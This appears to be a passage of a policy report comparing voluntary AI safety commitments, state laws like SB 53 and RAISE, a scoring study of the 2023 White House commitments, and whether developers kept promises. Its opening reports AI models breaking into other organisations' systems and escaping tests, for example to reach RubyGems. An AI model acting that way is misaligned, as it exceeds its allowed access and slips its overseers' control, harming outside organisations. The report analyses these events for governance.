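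Signing the code has not protected companies from this attention. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The incidents made the two companies obvious targets, so their treatment doesn't show that the AI Office is as strict with signatories as with everyone else. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months, so cooperation may have helped them avoid one.

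Signing has not guaranteed compliance either. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software components (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

It is unclear how far the law applies to testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, points out that the AI Act is product legislation, which mostly concerns products already on the market. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

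Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. Breaking a commitment would not in itself be illegal, but it would give the AI Office a more specific complaint than the Act's general wording does. Meta refused to sign the code, so the AI Office has no such commitments to cite against it.

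### Meta's two choices compared

Fourteen months after Meta rejected the EU code, Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord. At least four explanations fit both decisions, and other companies' behaviour helps distinguish between them.

Length and detail, the simplest explanation, don't seem to have decided these cases, though detail can put a company off. The code runs to dozens of pages and the accord to one, yet Microsoft and Amazon accepted the code but not the accord. xAI signed the code's longest and most technical chapter and turned down the two shorter ones.

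Copyright terms clearly mattered to xAI, and they could have mattered to Meta, which authors were suing over its use of books as training data. But copyright can't be the whole reason Meta hadn't signed. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, yet it was still not on the Commission's list more than a year later.

Politics might also explain the difference, since the Trump administration has been hostile to European technology rules and Zuckerberg had good reason to please the president. But the other American companies faced the same administration, and most of them signed the code. Zuckerberg has also resisted proposals from Washington. In a phone call with Trump in August 2026, he objected to a plan for a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers (The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on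 Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026)). He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but he wanted the regulator's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. Industry would have run both versions of the regulator then under discussion, according to Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026).

The remaining explanation is that the decision depends on whether anyone outside the company can hold it to a standard. The code has a regulator behind it. A FINRA-style body could presumably punish its members even if industry ran it. The accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls and lets it choose its auditor. Two weeks before the White House lunch, Zuckerberg said it was up to each AI company to make its technology safe, distancing himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated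 approach* (2026)). This view fits his positions on all three better than the other explanations do.

It doesn't fit every company. Microsoft and Amazon signed the text with a regulator behind it but not the accord, which had none. They sell cloud services to European businesses and governments, so legal certainty may matter more to them than to Meta, whose income comes mostly from advertising. Legal consequences are part of the attraction for such companies, because a signature is useful in practice only if a regulator recognises it.

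The comparison of Meta's choices has other weaknesses. Zuckerberg wrote only one of the two texts, and people tend to prefer their own drafts. A lot also happened in those fourteen months, including Meta's disclosure that a model had reached beyond its test environment. Meta might be more willing to sign a safety code now than it was in 2025, although it has not signed this one. Its signature on the accord is therefore poor evidence that it would join a framework in which officials examine its models.

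### What California and New York made compulsory

American states have turned some voluntary practices directly into law, with no code for developers to sign. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

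| Earlier voluntary practice | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy, as in the Seoul commitments | Large developers must publish a policy, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days |
| Reporting on what a model can and can't do, as in the 2023 commitments | Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model |
| Having outsiders test a model | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but need not use any |
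| Giving the government early access | No such duty |

SB 53 also goes beyond the earlier promises in a few ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation by a large developer.

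The most important change is that a large developer can now face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its own safety policy. Before 2026, a company could publish a strict policy and ignore it with little legal risk. However, the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer policies, because it lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the rest close to California's SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California allows, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

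Both laws mostly require companies to describe what they do. They add little work for a developer that already publishes safety policies and reports on its models, and they take away an advantage from rivals that don't. That may be one reason Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, although the company said it would prefer a federal standard.

The state laws also make a signature on a federal text less informative. A large developer that publishes a safety policy in 2026 may be keeping a voluntary commitment, complying with California law, or both. To see what a federal voluntary framework adds, an analyst has to look at measures that neither state requires, such as early government access or an outside audit.

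### Would a federal override make companies join?

Many developers would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones. Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on most state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers for a bill to override them. Neither an executive order nor a voluntary framework can cancel a state law by itself, so a developer that joined the August framework or signed the accord still has to obey California's laws.

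A federal scheme could nevertheless help companies obtain an override, because legislators may be more willing to remove state rules if something national already exists to replace them. In August 2025, OpenAI tried a version of this in a letter to Newsom about California's plans for AI rules. It suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU code. OpenAI had already done both, so the proposal would have let it satisfy state law with commitments it had made voluntarily.

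California accepted a small part of this idea. Under SB 53, state officials can let developers report incidents through a federal system instead, if its requirements are at least as strict. The provision covers federal guidance as well as federal law, so a voluntary system could qualify. The August framework probably doesn't, because it reportedly has no process for public incident reporting.

How much the prospect of an override encourages developers to join depends on timing. Suppose that following different state rules costs a developer $12 million a year, and joining a federal voluntary scheme costs $2 million. If joining raises the chance of an override from 30% to 50%, it saves the developer an expected $2.4 million, which is more than joining costs, so the developer joins. Joining saves nothing if an override looks impossible or if Congress has already passed one without conditions.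 Companies' interest in the federal scheme should therefore be highest while a bill is pending and its outcome is uncertain. Even then, free-riding weakens the incentive, because every developer would benefit from the override whether or not it had joined.

Congress could avoid both problems by overriding state rules only for companies that join the federal scheme and keep to its terms. Companies that stayed out would still have to follow California's and New York's laws, so developers would have a reason to join and to stay, much as the AI Act gives them a reason to sign the EU code.

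## Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

No law like the EU's AI Act backed the 2023 commitments, but their results are easier to study than those of most voluntary AI texts because Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on every commitment.

### What the companies promised

The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. Five of them apply only to models above a certain level of capability.

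| Commitment | What the companies promised | Only for powerful models? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts test models for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias | Yes |
| Information sharing | Join a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing information about risks with companies and governments | No |
| Weight security | Store unreleased weights securely, limit access to them and watch for insider threats | Yes |
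| Outside reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | Yes |
| Watermarking | Help people tell whether AI made a sound or an image | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publish major new models' abilities, limits and safety test results | Yes |
| Societal risks | Support research and staff working on bias, privacy and child protection | No |
| Greatest challenges | Use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people understand it | No |

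*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the White House text mentions neither open-sourcing nor principles for deciding whether to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger in testing, report it and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

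The September companies signed a slightly softer text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The July signatories had promised to give significant attention to a list of dangers when red-teaming, but the September signatories promised this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company that made an image generator could therefore reasonably decide not to test whether the model could copy itself.

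### How the scope clause affects what counts as a breach

The July text limits the five model-related commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and whether a company has broken its promise can depend on what "current" means. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, signed in July 2023. A year later it releases a model that is better than GPT-4 but weaker than a rival's latest, and publishes no safety report. Larkspur has broken its promise if "current" means July 2023, but if it means the day of release, the commitments don't require a report for this model.

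The first reading seems more natural, because the text names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the frontier. It also makes more sense as policy, since under the second reading only the company in the lead would have to test its models. But nobody was responsible for deciding which reading applied. The phrase "overall more powerful" is also vague for a model that is better than its rivals at coding and worse at everything else.

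The September text compares a new model with the company's own best. If Larkspur's new model were its strongest yet, releasing it without a report would be a breach, whatever its rivals had released. Larkspur could still release a smaller, cheaper model without a report.

Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024 without trying to decide whether that model was in scope, so a low score is not necessarily a breach. For example, they scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that may well have fallen outside the July clause. Microsoft lost a point because the model's technical report gave no test results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but the company may never have promised to publish those results for Phi-4.

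### How the study worked

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment, and worded each indicator in the commitments' own language. Each company scored 1 or 0 on each indicator, for 480 scores in all.

A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. The researchers first collected documents such as technical reports, blog posts and safety policies. They then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, about what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, and checked the sources it returned.

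Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team discussed the other 117. The researchers describe the 76% as substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Two people awarding points at random about half the time would agree on about half the scores, so 76% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

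### Google's score on outside reporting

Google's score on the fourth commitment shows how the method works.

1. *Find the promise.* Companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Such programmes pay outsiders for finding software flaws.
2. *Divide it into indicators.* The study has one for setting up a new bounty, contest or prize, and another for adding AI to an existing programme.
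3. *Score the first.* The new scheme has to cover the company's flagship AI and be open to outsiders, and a company-wide bounty programme does not count. The researchers found no new scheme at Google, so it scored 0.
4. *Score the second.* In 2023 Google had extended its existing programme to pay for reports of attacks specific to generative AI. It scored 1.
5. *Work out the result.* One point out of two gives Google 50% on this commitment. It earned 22 points on the other 28 indicators, so its overall score is 23 out of 30, or 77%.

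A reader can repeat these steps for any other company, because the study gives its criteria and a reason for every score.

The example also shows a problem with the rubric. The promise joins its two options with "or", so Google kept it in full by doing one of them, but it got only half marks. If either option were enough, eight companies would pass (all seven from the first round, plus Adobe) and eight would fail, raising the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

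### The results

The companies scored 53% on average, with a median of 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the next lowest score was 37%. No company met all 30 indicators.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Half the companies passed because their flagship models make no audio or images |
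| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do; 5 reported tests for severe dangers |
| Societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a US government consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government unpublished information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed danger |
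| Greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Outside reporting | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Weight security | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

Watermarking is the best-kept commitment even excluding the companies that passed by default because they don't make audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

The study's abstract gives 17% for weight security, with 11 companies scoring zero, while the detailed tables give 23%. The figures differ because the tables give Palantir full marks on the grounds that it does not build frontier models, while the abstract counts it as a zero.

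Default passes also affect the overall scores. Seven of Palantir's 14 points were for watermarking and weight security, where the researchers decided that the promise did not apply to it. Without default passes, the 16 companies together earned 220 of 444 possible points, just under 50%.

### What public disclosure can and cannot measure

Wang and colleagues measured what companies published, and companies may have done more or less than that. Most of the eight commitments do not require companies to publish anything. The exceptions are the commitment to public reporting and the one on red-teaming, which includes a promise to disclose testing and safety procedures. A company that guards its weights extremely well but publishes nothing about it could score zero for weight security.

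The researchers think it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made prominent promises and say they favour transparency. Scoring only what a company publishes also lets it control its score. The researchers accept that some secrecy is justified, since details about security could help thieves and a company may not be free to reveal what it shares with a government. But each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so they think others could disclose more without putting their models at risk.

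This answer is strong for bug bounties, which work only if outsiders know about them, but weaker for weight security. Announcing that an insider-threat programme exists probably wouldn't help anyone steal a model, but a cautious security team may still prefer to say nothing, and outsiders can infer very little from that silence about how safe the weights are.

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review gathered evidence another way, by asking the companies directly. Six of the seven first-round companies replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on outside reporting, information sharing and public reporting. The two methods give fairly similar results, although both depend on what companies choose to disclose.

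Scoring companies on published statements can also give them credit their conduct doesn't deserve. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming because they took part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce reported two external red-teaming exercises of its own but didn't get the point because it gave too few details. The other four may not have done more testing than Salesforce.

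Some companies earned points for work that began before the commitments existed. Two of Meta's points, for a climate project with Carnegie Mellon University and a free course on deep learning, are based on pages from 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a source from 2019. These companies were doing what they promised, but the 2023 commitments can't be why they started.

### What predicts a high score

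First-round companies scored 69% on average, and second-round companies scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the evidence deadline, so the first group's two extra months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the commitments required.

Frontier status predicts the scores even more closely. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Members automatically gained from two indicators on information sharing, because companies use the forum to exchange information about risks. But removing both reduces the gap only from 34 points to about 30.

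Frontier status and early joining are almost impossible to separate as explanations, because every forum member joined in the first round. Inflection, the only first-round company outside the forum, scored 37%, below the second-round average, which suggests that frontier status matters more. But Inflection is a single, unusual case, since Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. The bug bounty results instead suggest that early joining matters more, since Inflection had a bug bounty and only one of the nine companies that joined later did.

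The forum may also have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. Its four founding members all scored higher than Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. But the founders could equally have scored higher because they cared most about safety from the start.

Company size does not predict the scores well. Apple and Nvidia were two of the most valuable companies in the world in 2024, and they scored 13% and 50%. Anthropic was far smaller and scored 80%. Apple had signed only five months before the deadline, which may help explain its low score but not Nvidia's.

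The scores don't show that precise wording helps companies keep their commitments, even though it lets them see exactly what they have to do. The commitment on societal risks is the vaguest of the eight, with phrases such as "protecting children", yet it has a higher average score than the much more specific ones on weight security and bug bounties. Two companies met the most detailed red-teaming requirement, the list of dangers to test for, while eight got the point for using outside testers at all. Vague promises may be easier to get credit for, because where the wording was unclear, the researchers gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct pulled in the opposite direction. A better reason for wanting precise promises would be that they change conduct more, but the scores can't show whether they do.

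This study can't show whether companies are more likely to keep commitments that outsiders can easily check, because its scores counted only what outsiders could see. Companies scored far better on watermarking, which anyone can look for, than on weight security, which outsiders can't inspect. But hidden practices would have scored badly even if every company had followed them perfectly.

Companies' commercial interests fit the detailed scores better than the wording of the commitments does. Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising, and 15 of the 16 listed improper uses, which may help protect them legally. Only five published the results of tests for severe dangers. This explanation is conjecture too, but it would explain why scores differed so much between items within the same commitment.

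These patterns don't show what the commitments achieved, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, such as xAI.

### After the change of administration

The scores describe the companies before President Trump returned to office. Wang and colleagues revised the study in September 2025 but kept the December 2024 cutoff for evidence. The conference version published that October gives the average as 52% instead of 53%, but the difference does not reflect a change in the companies' conduct.

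The commitments stayed in place when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, because they were promises by companies and nothing in the text makes them depend on who is president. But the officials who had promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities had left the White House.

Anthropic's handling of the commitments is the clearest evidence of how much they still mattered. In November 2024 the company listed them among eight sets of voluntary commitments on a web page that tracked its progress. Wang and colleagues recommended that page as a model for other companies. Within months Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from the page. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletion about a week after it happened (OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*). Anthropic left up another Biden-era pledge, on sexual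 abuse imagery.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). So the commitments still had some reputational force in March 2025, at least for a company that cares about looking careful. A less closely watched signatory could probably have dropped them without anyone asking why.

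Anthropic has continued much of what it promised in 2023. In July 2026 it described outside red-teaming, bug bounties, controls on access to its models and a detailed report with each new model family. It linked these practices to other texts, such as the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. Because these promises overlap, Anthropic would have reasons to keep up most of this work even if it abandoned the 2023 text.

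Some of the commitments may also have expired by their own terms, because the companies meant to keep them only until regulations covered the same issues. California's SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model, and that report covers much of the sixth commitment, on public reporting. The 2023 text doesn't specify whether a state law counts as regulation. If it does, a legal duty in California has largely replaced the sixth commitment, but the commitment on bug bounties still stands because SB 53 doesn't require them.

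## Which promises on testing and safety policies were kept

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published by the end of 2024. Their scores don't show whether a company met a deadline or how it explained missing one, so it helps to track individual promises from the day a company made them.

Most promises get one of four verdicts. A promise is *kept* if the company did what the wording required by the deadline, and *kept late* if it did so afterwards. It is *changed* if the company publicly replaced it before it fell due, and *broken* if it fell due and the company didn't act.

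### Testing access after the Bletchley summit

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said in June that leading AI companies were committed to giving "early or priority access to models" for safety research, the New Statesman reported. At the summit he announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release.

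The written text was much weaker. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing. It also says that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". It contains no promise by any company to hand over a model, no deadline and no minimum testing period. In its press release, the UK government described the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

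By spring 2024, only Google DeepMind had given the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the government's new testing body, a model before deployment, according to a Politico report relayed by the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark of Anthropic called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at other companies mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and slowing releases.

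The newsletter treated this as a strong sign that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. When readers asked where the commitment was written down, nobody could find it. The fairest reading seems to be one reader's conclusion that there had probably been a verbal agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but not any specific written promise.

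Meta explained that it was an American company and should only have to comply with American rules. The Bletchley text gives this explanation some support, even if it sounds like an excuse, by describing governments as overseeing tests of models developed "within their countries".

Access improved later that year. In May 2024 UK AISI said it had tested one frontier model before deployment and that leading companies were engaging with it. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the total had reached 16 models by November. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that worked with it. The institute also tests models that are already public, so that total doesn't show how many it received before release. But the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded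 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore kept the spoken promise late, for at least some of their models. No similar public evidence shows that Meta kept it. None of the three companies broke the written text, because it did not commit them to anything definite.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety policy

At the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, governments got 16 AI developers to promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu.

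The companies also agreed that each policy had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. A company that couldn't keep a model below its level was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company sets its own level, so two companies could keep this promise with very different policies.

The UK government added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The list now has 20 organisations, including Nvidia, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

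In its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in March 2025. All twelve were among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Zhipu were among the eight signatories not on METR's list.

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish safety policies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not published one before the Seoul summit, and all three published their first in the week before the Paris summit or as it opened, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The promise added little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published policies before Seoul.

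xAI published only a draft by the deadline. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed Anthropic's deleted web page, pointed out that the draft applied to future models "not currently in development" and didn't explain how xAI would choose its safeguards. xAI promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May 2025, and missed that date as well. It published the finished policy on 20 August, more than six months after the Paris summit and 102 days after its own second deadline. It doesn't seem to have explained the delay.

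xAI kept its promise to publish a safety policy, but missed the summit deadline. On 31 July 2025, it agreed to sign the EU code's safety chapter, which requires signatories to have a safety policy. It published the final version of its policy three weeks later. The prospect of European enforcement may have prompted this, although xAI may simply have been finishing its draft.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

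OpenAI made a more expensive promise on 5 July 2023, to the public rather than to a government. It announced a new "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though news reports often shortened this to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would have promised the team 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If its total supply grew to 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 units would be 2% of the total.

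OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even this. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it had never received close to 20%. The team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

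The most reasonable verdict is that OpenAI broke this promise, because the team that was to use the computing no longer exists and OpenAI has not said that anyone else got the team's share. However, the four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that safety research in other teams counts towards the total. No outsider can check this, because the company has never published how much computing it had secured or how much the team received.

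### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card 22 days later and a fuller version at the end of April. Google said at the time that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model in March, so people were already exposed to any danger the card might have described.

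In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)). Companies that signed the commitments had agreed to "publicly report" what their models could do and to disclose whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

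Google kept this promise, but late. It did publish a safety report, and the Seoul text doesn't require one on the day of release. But the main use of a safety report is to let people judge a model before they rely on it, and a delay of several weeks is long when a model may have a serious rival within months.

The campaign also led Google DeepMind to confirm that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing the model. In 2024 it had been the only company to give the institute early access, but nothing in writing required it to do so again.

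### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the promise covered deployment as well as development.

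This promise applied when a condition was met, rather than on a set date. Anthropic never publicly paused under it, and said it had the necessary safeguards ready each time. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security level, Anthropic changed the policy so that this level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its fixed rule on pausing with a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Some of the reports go to outside reviewers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which made the change, also separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix on competitors keeps a much narrower version of the old promise, under which Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the race and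 considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. Anthropic (2026) said the revision resulted from more than two years' experience with the policy. The company had found it hard to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and thought no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

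Anthropic lists further versions from 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. Counting the version before these, it issued four in thirteen weeks. The first four had taken 20 months. Between its two risk reports of 2026, Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, but it made the Seoul commitments together with other companies and at the request of two governments. Those commitments still include a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, so even this promise, the strongest in the text, limits a company only as much as the company chooses.

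### Whether a revision is a breach

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself so that it couldn't back out later.

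A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, saying his own remarks had been clear and consistent. Another commenter disputed that exception because Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

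In general, there is good reason to let companies revise their safety policies. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew how to test for most of the dangers, and keeping a bad test just because the old policy required it would make nobody safer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for giving up hard commitments, but thinks that openly withdrawing a promise shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. He considers a silent change just before a release especially bad.

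Whether a developer that changes a promise has broken it depends on both when and why it made the change. Say an invented developer, Larkspur, promises to stop work on any model that passes a certain hacking test. If it learns that the test measures memory instead of hacking skill and replaces it before any model has passed, few people would call this a breach. But if it drops the test a week after its new model passes, because a rival is about to launch, it has avoided the promise just when it was supposed to apply.

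Anthropic's revision falls between the two. The company announced and explained the change openly, and no model is publicly known to have triggered the pause. It also learned from experience that thresholds are hard to measure. But competition was also a main reason for the change, and Anthropic knew about competition in 2023. A promise to pause is useful mostly because competitors might not pause. The verdict is "changed", and critics are right that the revision removed the part of the policy that would have been hardest to keep.

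Dario Amodei has since defended the revision as necessary for flexibility, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had created a second, weaker document, the Frontier Compliance Framework it published to comply with California's SB 53, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. A company can thus keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put less into the text that a state can enforce. Amodei responded to the general criticism by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biological questions.

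For a forecaster, whether a promise will still exist when it is needed matters more than whether a company's conduct counts as a breach. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, lasted 29 months. If a company has a 20% chance each year of dropping a clause, the clause has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of surviving three years. If the company would then have an 80% chance of obeying it, the clause has about a 41% chance of working in the third year.

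### Promises that have held so far

Government testing has lasted longer than many people expected in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their agreements with the American institute, now CAISI, in 2026, after changes of president and of the institute's purpose. UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute, also kept testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions an incident that UK AISI reported from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. A tester that publishes problems with a model is more useful than one that only confirms it had access.

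Developers also benefit from testing, because they get the institutes' findings for free. Neither government has published a rule that a failed test stops a release. Developers have kept the promise partly because doing so usually hasn't delayed anything by much.

Anthropic has also kept the promise, made with its revised policy, to publish a risk report every three to six months. The first is from February 2026 and the second came out on 14 August, close to the six-month limit. The second runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. These embarrassing details suggest that the report is more than advertising.

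Anthropic made the newest promise on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had dropped its rule on pausing nine months earlier, so the delay weakens the argument that a developer will slow down only if it has bound itself in advance.

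It is too early to call this promise kept, and the pause may be small. Smaller research projects are continuing, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Outsiders also can't see when a training run starts unless the company tells them.

### What outside assessors found in 2026

A company can fully follow its safety policy and still misjudge the risk. METR has examined this possibility at Anthropic more closely than anyone has publicly examined it at another developer.

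Anthropic argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

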